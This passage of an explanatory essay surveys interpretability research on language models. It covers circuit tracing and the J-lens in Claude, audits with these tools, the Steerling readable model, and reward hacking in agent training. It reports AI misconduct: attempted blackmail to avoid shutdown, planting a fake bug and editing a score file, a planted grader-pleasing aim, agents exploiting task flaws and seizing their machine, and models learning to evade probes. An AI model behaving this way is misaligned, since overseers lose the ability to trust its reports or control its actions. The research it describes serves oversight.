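Multiplication shows that explaining a network can depend on knowing the right mathematics. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) warned that exact analysis would be harder for operations other than addition. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) says the earlier paper found that networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use all the frequencies, with no clear pattern. Nguyen relabelled the numbers by their discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition.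 Modulo 7, for instance, 3 is the first power of 3 and 5 is the fifth, so their product is the sixth power, which is 1. This matches ordinary multiplication, since 15 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 1. The relabelling let Nguyen extend the Clock explanation to multiplication. Number theorists have known about discrete logarithms for centuries. If a network had found mathematics new to people, it might have looked just as patternless, and nobody would have known how to relabel the numbers.

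A small network isn't necessarily easy to explain either. The networks in *AlgZoo*, a collection trained on simple tasks, each have fewer than 1,500 weights, less than a hundredth as many as the adding network. Its creators think that researchers are not close to fully understanding them, by the creators' own standard. They expect that networks with a few hundred weights will have to become easy to understand before people can fully understand a language model with billions.

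## What researchers can read inside large language models

Researchers have begun studying large language models without first fully explaining small networks. They identify the parts of a model's processing that they can recognise and leave the rest unexplained. Anthropic has done the most detailed studies, on its own Claude models, whose weights it can access.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

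A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes by predicting one token at a time. In each layer of a transformer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then many neurons, simple units that each output a single number, process it. The obvious way to read the network is to collect the texts that make a neuron respond strongly and see what they have in common.

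In image networks, researchers found some neurons that responded to wheels or to cars. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that most neurons in language models turned out to be "an incoherent pastiche of many different words and concepts". A model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts. Researchers call this superposition.

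Suppose a model has only two neurons but three concepts to represent: cats, taxes and snow. It can use the outputs (1, 0) for cats, (−0.5, 0.87) for taxes and (−0.5, −0.87) for snow. To detect taxes, a later layer multiplies the first neuron's output by −0.5 and the second's by 0.87, and adds the results. The sum is about 1 for a text about taxes and −0.5 for a text about cats or snow. This works well as long as few texts involve all three concepts, because the outputs for those texts cancel to zero. But a researcher who studies only the first neuron will find that it responds to all three concepts.

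A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover the separate concepts. Researchers train it to rebuild the model's activity from a long list of features, using only a few of them at a time. In the usual version, gradient descent reduces

error = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|f|

Here x is the model's activity, x̂ is the rebuilt version and each f is the strength of one feature. The first term is large when the rebuilt activity is inaccurate, and the second is large when many features are active. For a text about taxes, the autoencoder should learn to describe the pair (−0.5, 0.87) as one unit of a single tax feature.

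Researchers, or another AI model, name each of the autoencoder's features after reading the texts that activate it most. Amodei mentions a feature for hedging or hesitating and another for genres of music that express discontent. When Anthropic's researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. They found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei believes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

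A list of features does not show how one leads to another. For that, researchers use a transcoder, which learns to predict the output of a layer of neurons from its input, again using only a few features at a time. It can therefore replace the neurons.

### Tracing answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this approach to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. They trained a transcoder with 30 million features and replaced all the model's neurons with it. The resulting "replacement model" only approximates the original. For each prompt, they copied the original model's attention and added a correction for whatever the features missed, but they could not interpret the correction.

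The researchers then calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers each later feature and the final answer. They draw these influences as a diagram called an attribution graph, remove the weak links and group similar features by hand. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes the method and applies it to simple behaviours of an 18-layer language model.

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it gives only a hypothesis about Claude itself. Lindsey and colleagues test the hypothesis by suppressing or adding a group of features in Claude and checking whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

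For example, researchers asked Claude to complete the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In their graph of Claude's internal features, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so Claude may also have memorised that the two cities go together.

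Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise and find a rhyme only at the end of the line, since a language model produces one token at a time. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Claude wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". In 25 other poems, they added a feature for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Claude ended the next line with that word 70 per cent of the time. They found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they studied, and do not know whether Claude failed to plan in the others or the transcoder missed the plan.

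Claude uses two methods at once to add 36 and 59. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other works out that the last digit is 5, because 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. But when Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They explain that Claude learned to describe addition by imitating people's descriptions, but learned to add using whatever method gradient descent found. An auditor therefore can't find out how a model reached a decision just by asking it.

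The same "6 plus 9" feature was active when Claude completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Claude had to supply the year, 1995, which is 1959 plus the volume number. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. Claude had learned a general method for addition that it could also use to date a journal, though nobody had told it that the task involved addition.

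These examples are strong evidence that researchers can read some of what happens inside a language model. But Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from the successes. Even in those examples, they explain only a small part of what the model does. When Claude gives the opposite of "small", for instance, an important step works by changing which parts of the prompt the model attends to, and the graphs don't show this. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post about this research, Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that they do not understand how models do most of what they do.

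### Words that Claude is ready to use

In July 2026, Anthropic published a different way of reading Claude. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a method for finding the words that a model is ready to say at each point in its processing, whether or not it goes on to say them. The researchers used it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

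Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change in one layer's activity affects the last layer. The effect differs from text to text, so they average it over a thousand texts:

J = average of (change in the last layer's activity ÷ change in this layer's activity)
word scores = U × norm(J × h)

Here h is the activity the researchers want to read. Multiplying it by J translates it into the terms of the last layer, "norm" rescales it, and U is the model's own table for turning the last layer's activity into a score for every token. The result is a ranked list of words. Averaging over many texts mostly cancels out accidental effects, such as a change that may happen to raise the score of "spider" in one text.

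When Claude completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared high on the list in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained it. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

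They use "J-space" for the activity made up of a few of these word directions. It never accounts for more than about a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, but it has a disproportionately large role in reasoning. The researchers identified the activity for each hidden step, such as "spider", without using the J-lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as predicted on 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the much larger outside part did so on 28 per cent, and on only 6 per cent when they also kept the J-space from changing in response.

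A good deal of what Claude does bypasses the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude answered "French" when they asked which language the passage was in, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when they asked for a famous author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

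The researchers then suppressed the ten strongest word directions at each token, except those for words Claude was about to say. In the heaviest version of this test, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while results on multiple-choice questions and on judging the mood of a text hardly changed. Anthropic summarises this as Claude losing its "higher-order cognitive functions", but the detailed results are more mixed, because summarising, translating and recalling trivia also suffered. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when Claude could write out its working, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

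The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness, and Anthropic invited two of the theory's developers to comment. They see many parallels but also differences. For example, the theory predicts special workspace neurons in the brain, while the J-space shares its neurons with everything else in the model (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). The commentary also includes a replication, which matters more for the question of control. Neel Nanda, who worked out the small adding network and now leads a team at Google DeepMind, reproduced some of the findings on a model with public weights. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model.

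Gurnee and colleagues predicted from their account of the J-space that if Claude reasons silently with words it is ready to say, then changing what it would say when interrupted should also change what it does when nobody interrupts. They took ten thousand half-finished tasks, added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" to each, and trained Haiku 4.5 to answer thoughtfully. They did not train it on the rest of each task.

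They tested it on transcripts in which an AI agent had failed to find a software bug, planted one itself, and now had to report on its progress. On a scale from 0 for a full confession to 1 for presenting the bug as real, the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although nobody had asked the model to reflect. When the researchers suppressed 176 words related to ethics and reflection in the J-space, the score rose to 0.22. In a second test of honesty, suppressing such words reversed only part of the improvement. An AI model did the scoring, but this is still the kind of evidence an explanation needs, because the researchers predicted the effect of a change and then found it.

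### Reading a model during an audit

Companies test models for bad behaviour before release, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Gurnee and colleagues could study this problem directly.

In one test, Claude manages a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut Claude down that day. As Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, the J-lens listed words such as "leverage", "scandal" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then suppressed about 30 words related to testing and pretence. Claude wrote that it was in a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent. It attempted blackmail in 13 runs, having done so in none of 180 runs before the suppression.

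In most of the remaining runs Claude still refused on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour did not depend only on recognising the test. The 13 attempts show that the ordinary test gave too favourable a result, but they don't reliably indicate how often Claude would make such attempts in real situations, because a model with some of its concepts suppressed differs somewhat from the one people use.

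Gurnee and colleagues also applied the J-lens to transcripts from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model could not find a bug in some code, so it decided to plant one and present it as a discovery. The J-lens listed "panic" when the model changed course and "fake" as it wrote about adding the bug. In another, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that contained the score, while the J-lens listed "manipulation". A close reading of the transcripts would have shown what the model did, but the J-lens added evidence that the model represented its action as deceptive, which makes an innocent mistake less likely.

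Finding a bad tendency before it leads to bad behaviour is harder. Researchers practise this on models they have trained to misbehave. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team gave a model a hidden flaw and several others looked for it. More than one team found it, some with the help of tools for reading the model's internal activity.

Gurnee and colleagues tried the J-lens on a model with a hidden aim of pleasing the automatic graders used in its training, including by catering to their known biases. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words even when the model answered unrelated questions, such as what 17 times 23 is. They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim. The logit lens, an older method of reading words from a model's activity, did not find them.

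That is a promising result, but the researchers knew what they were looking for. An auditor without that knowledge would have to notice two words among ordinary ones such as "chat" and "assistant", and guess that they mattered. A model that acquires an aim by accident may also represent it less obviously than one that researchers trained to have it.

### The dispute over the field's record

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that a decade of attempts to reverse-engineer networks has produced excitement but almost no lasting results. One early method highlighted the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. A 2020 paper found that the highlights barely changed when researchers replaced the learned values in some of the network's layers with random numbers, so the method can't have been showing what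 the network had learned.

Research on language models has produced similar disappointments. Researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model, but the pattern vanished when they used a different collection of text. A DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-weight model that handled one task, but those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. DeepMind also used sparse autoencoders to try to detect harmful intent in users' messages. The autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline, and in March 2025 the company announced that it was giving sparse autoencoder research lower priority.

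Hendrycks and Hiscott think these failures have a deeper cause. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can grasp takes up perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture everything the model does, the model would not need terabytes of weights. An explanation that covers only the main patterns leaves out the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The two recommend studying patterns across many neurons instead, much as meteorologists study pressure systems rather than molecules. Hendrycks has worked on such methods.

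They argue convincingly against hoping to explain a whole model, but an auditor does not need to explain all of Claude's weights to answer a narrower question, such as whether it represents a situation as fake. The J-lens, which appeared a year after their article, is also closer to what they recommend than to tracing single neurons. Their point about rare cases is harder to answer, since Lindsey and colleagues got good results from only a quarter of ordinary prompts.

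In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) is much more sympathetic to the field, but he also doubts that it has made AI safer so far, and writes that he still has no success story to point to. He gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that began to flatter its users to an extreme degree. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, none of this involved identifying a mechanism inside the model.

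The audits of 2026 come closer to answering Potts, but they don't fully do so. The misconduct in the published Opus 4.6 cases was already visible in the transcripts, and researchers had planted the hidden aims. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in reading models' internals, because he expects behavioural tests to fail eventually as the stakes rise and the situations become more adversarial.

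Amodei argues that there is little time left to learn how AI models work. He compares testing a model for deception by watching its behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is very unreliable. He wants a scan that detects lying, power-seeking and other faults with high probability, and in 2025 he bet that one would exist within five to ten years. But he thought that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he considers it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how such systems work. Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

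Anthropic also hopes to profit from interpretability, so outside researchers need to check its optimistic claims. But Amodei's argument for urgency does not depend on his optimism. If his estimates are right, the tools may well arrive years after the systems they are meant to examine, which supports the premise that capability grows faster than understanding.

Some sceptics use the bitter lesson to argue that any improvement based on understanding a network amounts to building in human knowledge, and that scale will eventually make it worthless. Potts replies that understanding can also help methods scale. For example, transformers need some way to represent word order. Researchers found the limits of the original method by studying what trained transformers had learned, and replaced it with methods that work for much longer texts.

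The reply is good, but it also supports Soares, who expects that understanding networks will make them more capable before it makes them safe. Potts can list several performance improvements that came from looking inside networks, but no comparable success in safety.

### How much of a mess

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares predicts that understanding language models will "reveal an incredible mess". Studies of Claude partly support this. Claude adds by combining a rough estimate with a memorised table of last digits. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it reaches "Austin" by a shortcut as well as by reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues found several such routes at once in almost every prompt they studied, some of which competed. They call the "massive complexity" behind even simple answers their most consistent finding.

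But the parts they could read were mostly sensible. The estimate and the last digit together give the right sum, and the "6 plus 9" feature works in journal citations as well as in arithmetic. Claude uses many of the same features to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. It also shares more features between languages than a smaller model does, so the more capable model was more orderly in this respect, at least in this comparison.

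It is hard to say which description fits the whole model better, because the tools find tidy structure more easily than mess. The model may really be messy on the three-quarters of prompts that gave no clear picture, or the method may have missed structure that better tools would find, as happened with the networks for modular multiplication until someone relabelled the numbers. Neither study identifies what, if anything, Claude is ultimately trying to achieve, which is the part of Soares's prediction that matters most for control.

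### What the tools miss

Lindsey and colleagues warn that an audit with their method would very likely miss an important problem, so a clean result should lower an auditor's suspicion only slightly. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous hidden aim, and her tools would find such an aim 30 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. If she finds nothing, her estimate should fall only to about 7 per cent. With tools that found 95 per cent of such aims, it should fall to about half a per cent. Nobody knows the detection rate for aims that arise by accident, because researchers can measure it only on aims they planted.

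An explanation may also be wrong about the parts it covers. The replacement model can reach Claude's answer by a different route, and its unexplained corrections can hide an important step. Tests on the original model reveal some of these errors, but researchers often have to make large changes to get an effect. To make Claude give a synonym of "small" instead of an antonym, Lindsey and colleagues had to add the new features at six times their normal strength. A change that large shows that the features can control the answer, but it is weaker evidence of what they do at normal strength.

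The J-lens can display only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two words. It lists concepts without showing how they relate, so a list with "user", "deceive" and "assistant" would not show who is deceiving whom. The researchers cannot make sense of some of its lists.

Most importantly for control, Gurnee and colleagues cannot predict whether a task will involve the J-space. They found that practised, automatic processing often bypasses it, as when Claude continued writing in Spanish. They warn that a harmful behaviour might become automatic in the same way if training rewarded it often enough. An auditor relying on the J-lens might then see nothing unusual in the list of words while the model carried out the behaviour.

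## Language models trained to be readable

Anthropic's researchers study Claude after training, which did not reward the network for keeping its concepts separate. Developers could instead change the training to make the resulting models easier to read. How much this would help depends on why language models are so hard to read. The cause may be the training method, or the models may be complicated because they describe a complicated world.

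### The method or the world

People who worry about AI often call language models "giant inscrutable matrices", because a model's weights are large grids of numbers. The phrase suggests that some other kind of AI would be easier to understand. The 2023 essay *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* argues that such a kind is unlikely to exist.

The argument's first premise is that general intelligence has only ever come from huge numbers of simple, connected units. Our ancestors became cleverer by growing larger brains, even though large heads made childbirth dangerous. Flying animals, which have to stay light, packed smaller neurons more tightly. Engineers spent decades writing specialised programs to recognise images or translate text, then neural networks that a student could build overtook those programs in a few years. According to the essay, this doesn't prove that intelligence needs such a network,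 but nobody has found another way.

Networks made of matrices are also the easiest of this kind to inspect. A researcher can copy a language model's weights to her own computer, read every number exactly, and rerun a calculation as often as she likes. The neurons in a brain fire at irregular times, and in a network made of physical components, reading the strength of one connection might take a lot of work.

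People write about everything that exists and much that doesn't, so any model that predicts their writing well has to represent nearly all of it. The essay predicts with high confidence that any other kind of model that predicted text as well as a transformer would be very hard to read at first.

That prediction is plausible, but it covers only part of the difficulty. The text determines roughly how many concepts a language model has, but training packs them into shared neurons, and a better arrangement could make them easier to find, just as a good catalogue lets you find the books on poisons in a library too large to read. The small networks that learned either the Clock or the Pizza for the same sums show that changing the architecture can change what there is to read. The essay itself accepts that people can suggest ways to make current models easier to interpret.

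Some people argue that powerful AI will always be a mass of numbers. Images and sounds reach a computer as long lists of numbers, they say, and judging them means weighing many pieces of evidence to arrive at a probability, so any program that does this well will end up as something like a large matrix. They conclude that if nobody can make such systems safe, people can only stop building them or hope that the systems treat them kindly. Others deny that opaque AI is inevitable. Developers choose opaque methods because they work best, but people could agree to use a less effective method if they thought the better one might kill them.

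People also disagree about the resources needed to make models readable. Optimists hope to automate the reading with general methods that translate a network's contents into well-organised programs, using little extra computation. Sceptics reply that working out how to do this takes skilled labour, which is scarcer than computing power, so a company will gain more by training another opaque model. This argument is close to Sutton's own reason for preferring general methods, and it is why the resources needed for readability matter.

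### How Steerling represents concepts

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much capability a language model loses by being readable. They work at Guide Labs, which offers its readable model, Steerling, through a product called Clarity, so they have a commercial interest in finding a small loss. Steerling is a diffusion language model with about 8 billion weights. It writes by filling in blanks, in any order, within blocks of 64 tokens.

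To build a list of concepts, the team first had a language model tag 44 million short passages, and then grouped about 500 million tags into 33,732 concepts, such as academic and commercial publishing. A smaller model labelled the training text, about 11 billion passages, with these concepts.

The team showed nine volunteers or staff the words most typical of each of 100 concepts to check that the concepts meant something to people. Participants judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55 per cent of responses and seemed incoherent in 17 per cent. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. Names written by the language model averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people.

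Steerling's concept module sits between the last layer of the network and its output. In an ordinary model, the last layer produces a list of numbers, h. The model multiplies h by a list of weights for each token, W, to get that token's score. The module splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + e
score = k·W + u·W + e·W

Each concept has its own direction, as in a sparse autoencoder, but Steerling learns these directions during its main training. The part k is the sum of the named concepts' directions, each multiplied by how active its concept is. The part u is the same sum for 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learned on its own, and e is whatever remains.

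Suppose the token "publisher" gets a score of 9, of which 3 comes from named concepts, 5 from unnamed concepts and 1 from the remainder. A user can break down the 3 further and might find that the publishing concept contributed 2. The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at a time, so the list of contributing concepts stays short.

The sum is always exact because e is defined as whatever the other parts leave over, so anyone could split any model's activity this way. Training has to make the concepts account for most of that activity and match their names, so Madsen and colleagues added three terms to the usual error.

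One term penalises the module when it misses a labelled concept or detects one that isn't there. Each label applies to a whole passage, so the module only has to find the concept somewhere in it. If the module gives a concept probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 at three tokens, the probability for the passage is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. A second term trains the unnamed concepts to represent what the labelled ones leave out, and a third penalises overlap between the two groups. The team also randomly dropped some of the remainder during training so that the model would learn not to depend on it.

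### Four measures of readability

Madsen and colleagues use four measures. Concept loss measures how well the module detects labelled concepts in new text, and independence loss measures how much the named and unnamed parts overlap. Concept contribution is the share of a token's score that comes from concepts rather than the remainder. For alignment, another language model rates from 1 to 5 how well each concept's name fits the tokens that the concept makes more likely.

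They trained small models of various sizes with several fixed amounts of computation and fitted a curve to each of the four measures, all of which improved with more computation. They then used the curves to predict Steerling's results, first from its total computation and then from its size and amount of training text.

| Measure | Predicted from computation | Predicted from size and text | Steerling |
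|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Alignment (higher is better) | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.770 |

The predictions for contribution and alignment were fairly accurate. The two predictions for independence loss were wrong in opposite directions, although the second curve had fitted the small models better. Madsen and colleagues describe the first error as favourable, but the second means that the named and unnamed concepts overlapped far more than expected.

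More training did not always make Steerling more readable. The overlap rose sharply in the last third of the main training run, and the team traced the rise partly to a schedule that had looked harmless in small tests. A further training stage reduced the overlap, but it rose again to 2.863 when the team trained the model to follow instructions.

Concept contribution counts unnamed concepts as well as named ones, so a high value doesn't guarantee that a user can understand the result. In the "publisher" example, it is 8/9, or 0.89. It would still be 0.89 if named concepts supplied only 0.5 of the score and unnamed ones 7.5, but a user would then understand very little of the result.

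A concept loss of 0.002 also doesn't show how many concepts the module detects. A passage contains few of the 33,732 concepts, so a module could achieve a low loss by treating every concept as almost certainly absent. If passages had ten labelled concepts each, a module that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have a loss of about 0.0027.

A concept can also encode information that its name doesn't suggest. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The breakdown of the score would still be correct, but a user would think sport explained a prediction when gender did.

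The module's position matters most for control, because the module shows which concepts the last layer passes to the output but not how the earlier layers arrived at them. Madsen and colleagues don't claim to make the whole model understandable. A second limitation is that most of their concepts are topics, though some describe tone or concern alignment. An investigator's report and a swindler's email might both activate a concept for fraud, and an auditor needs to know which of the two the model is writing.

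They also tested whether people could control Steerling by adding a concept's direction to its activity. After the main training run, about a third of 72 sampled concepts never became active at any strength. The team then trained the model to respond to these additions, and its average score for expressing the chosen concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2. Asking the earlier model for the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 but produced much more fluent text. On a combined score for concept expression and fluency, the retrained model got 1.148 with added directions, and the earlier model got 1.156 with prompts.

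### The cost in capability

Madsen and colleagues conclude that readability imposes a small, fixed cost that doesn't grow with scale. They trained ordinary models and models with a concept module on the same text, and fitted this formula to the error, L:

L = L∞ + A/P^α + B/D^β

P is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and L∞ is again the error that no amount of scaling removes. The other symbols are fitted constants.

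The formula fitted to the small models predicted an error of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual error was 2.72. This means Steerling gave the right token roughly 10 per cent less probability than predicted. A simpler formula without L∞ was off by 0.47. Steerling used about 250 times as much computation as the largest of the small models, so this was a demanding test, and the formula did fairly well.

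The evidence that the performance penalty stays small is weaker. Madsen and colleagues say their experiments cover a thousandfold range of compute, but their target budgets for models with a concept module span only a factor of about 31, from 10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations. For diffusion models like Steerling, they estimate the limiting loss L∞ at 1.94 with the module (uncertainty range 0.14 to 2.47) and 2.66 without it (1.95 to 2.84). Taken literally, these estimates mean that readable models would eventually do better than ordinary ones. But the ranges overlap, so it's unclear from the fits which would do better at a very large scale.

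Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling with other developers' models, which were trained on different data. On seven standard tests, Steerling averaged 51.6 per cent. Llama 2 7B averaged 48.2, Llama 3 8B 60.0, OLMo 2 7B 67.3, and LLaDA 8B, another diffusion model, 61.8. Steerling was about 11 per cent below the average of the six models in the comparison, all of which used 2 to 16 times as much computation. After instruction training, it was 26 per cent below the average of five models on a different set of tests.

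Part of this gap surely comes from less computation and from the team's mistakes, such as using too little mathematics and code at first and hiding too much of the text late in the run. Measuring how much of the gap is due to readability would require a comparison with an otherwise identical 8-billion-weight model without the module.

The module makes up about 4 per cent of Steerling's weights, and Madsen and colleagues expect it to fall below 1 per cent in frontier models. This assumes that the list of concepts stays at its current length, which is far short of the billion concepts Amodei estimates, and Madsen and colleagues hope to reach millions. With the current layout, a million named concepts would need about 8.2 billion weights at Steerling's width, as many as the rest of the model. The team might compress the weights for named concepts, as they already do for unnamed ones, but in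 their tests compression made the model rely more on the remainder.

### Networks with most weights set to zero

Adding a module at the end of a network doesn't make the earlier layers any easier to understand. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI tried to make the layers themselves easier to understand by training small transformers with nearly all the weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then looked for the smallest part of the network that could do a simple task, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a quotation in a program. On average, this part was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary network that predicted text equally well, and the researchers could follow some of the computations connection by connection.

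But these networks needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability. The researchers also found it hard to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Steerling needs much less computation, but people can read much less of what it does.

### Steering training with interpretability tools

Developers could also keep the architecture unchanged and use interpretability tools to decide what a model learns. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes this and calls it "intentional design". Goodfire is an interpretability company, so it stands to profit if developers adopt the idea.

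A model trained on worked mathematics problems in which the writer talks like a pirate will get better at mathematics and also start to talk like a pirate. Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to see which features a training example would strengthen, then try to keep the mathematics and discard the pirate talk. Deleting the directions that represent pirate talk from each update fails, because gradient descent finds another way to represent the same habit. Goodfire says other methods work, and it imagines a language model that checks every training example against written principles and decides what the model being trained should learn from it.

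The company argues that this fits the bitter lesson, because people would spend more computation on guiding gradient descent, which is already a general method, rather than write their own knowledge into the network. That is a fair reading of Sutton, provided computers can do most of the interpretation. If people had to inspect the features themselves, the method would scale no better than the hand-built systems that Sutton criticised.

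The main objection is that a network trained to satisfy a tool may learn to evade it. Suppose researchers build a probe that detects false statements from a model's internal activity, and then train the model not to trigger the probe. Gradient descent can make the model more truthful, or it can make the model represent false statements in a form that the probe misses. Either change lowers the error, but the second may be easier, and it would leave the researchers unable to detect false statements that the model still makes.

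Goodfire accepts that simple versions fail in this way. In its work on hallucinations, the false statements that models make up, it ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model and used the result as a reward. Training could then change the model's text, but not the frozen copy's activity when processing that text. Goodfire reports that this reduced hallucinations and kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. These results are encouraging, but they come from the company itself and concern one fairly simple fault. A model could still learn to write false statements that the frozen copy represents as true.

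Developers who train a model with an interpretability tool can't then use the same tool as an independent test. Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. This helps only if the two sets have different blind spots, and two tools that both look for concepts as directions in a network's activity may well miss the same things.

The objection applies to Steerling too. Madsen and colleagues trained it directly to lower its concept loss and independence loss, and they encouraged a high contribution by dropping part of the remainder. The original training did not directly target the fourth measure, alignment. But when they later taught the model to respond to added concepts, they also rewarded it for linking each concept to its typical words, which is close to what alignment measures. Good results on all four measures therefore show mainly that the training worked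 as intended, and are much weaker evidence that an auditor could catch a fault nobody had trained for.

### Keeping pace with the frontier

Readable models could probably keep pace if "readable" means only that people can see which concepts affect the output. The module is a small part of a large network, and there is no sign yet that its cost grows. OpenAI's results make it much less likely that a fully readable network could compete soon, since few companies would pay a hundred times as much for the same ability.

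A convincing test would compare two models, each perhaps a hundred times Steerling's scale, trained on the same data with the same amount of computation, one with a concept module and one without. The readable model would have to score almost as well as the other, and its named concepts alone would have to account for most of its output. Researchers would then plant hidden aims in both models, and auditors who didn't know what to look for would have to find clearly more of them in the readable one. Researchers would need to repeat the audit after heavy reinforcement learning, because Steerling's training stopped before that stage and a strong reward could lead a model to use its concepts in ways that no longer match their names.

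## Agents trained by reward, and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Steerling's developers stopped before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that matters most for agents. An agent is a language model connected to tools. It can run commands on a computer, edit files or search the web, read the result, and choose its next step. A model learns much about how people do these things by predicting text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train it to finish long tasks, often using tasks that a computer can score.

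### How reward shapes an agent

Programming suits this training because a scorer can run the agent's code against a set of tests. The agent attempts a task several times, the scorer gives each attempt a reward, and gradient descent makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. In GRPO, one of the learning rules that people designed for language models, the strength of the push depends on

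advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

where the average and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, cover all the attempts at that task. Suppose an agent tries eight times to fix a bug and gets 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Two attempts pass. In one the agent fixed the bug, and in the other it found the expected answers and copied them. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so both of these attempts get an advantage of 1.73, while the six failures get −0.58. Training pushes equally hard towards fixing bugs and towards copying answers, because the reward doesn't record how the agent passed.

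Now suppose the task is broken and no honest attempt can pass. If one attempt in eight passes by cheating, its advantage is 2.65. The rule reinforces rare successes more strongly, which helps on a hard task, but when the task is impossible it reinforces cheating.

OpenAI found both kinds of case when it reviewed its own training runs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate software without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw in the set-up, obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward. It had asked in its reasoning (the text a model writes for itself before acting) whether this was allowed, and answered "We just need solve. Fine."

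A longer technical report from OpenAI describes another task, in which an agent had to publish a post showing a particular "last updated" time on a website that had no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and got its reward. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks, but says that the scale of its training makes it hard to catch them all. It also finds it hard to separate cheating from clever shortcuts, which users sometimes want.

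### Eleven hours or 270

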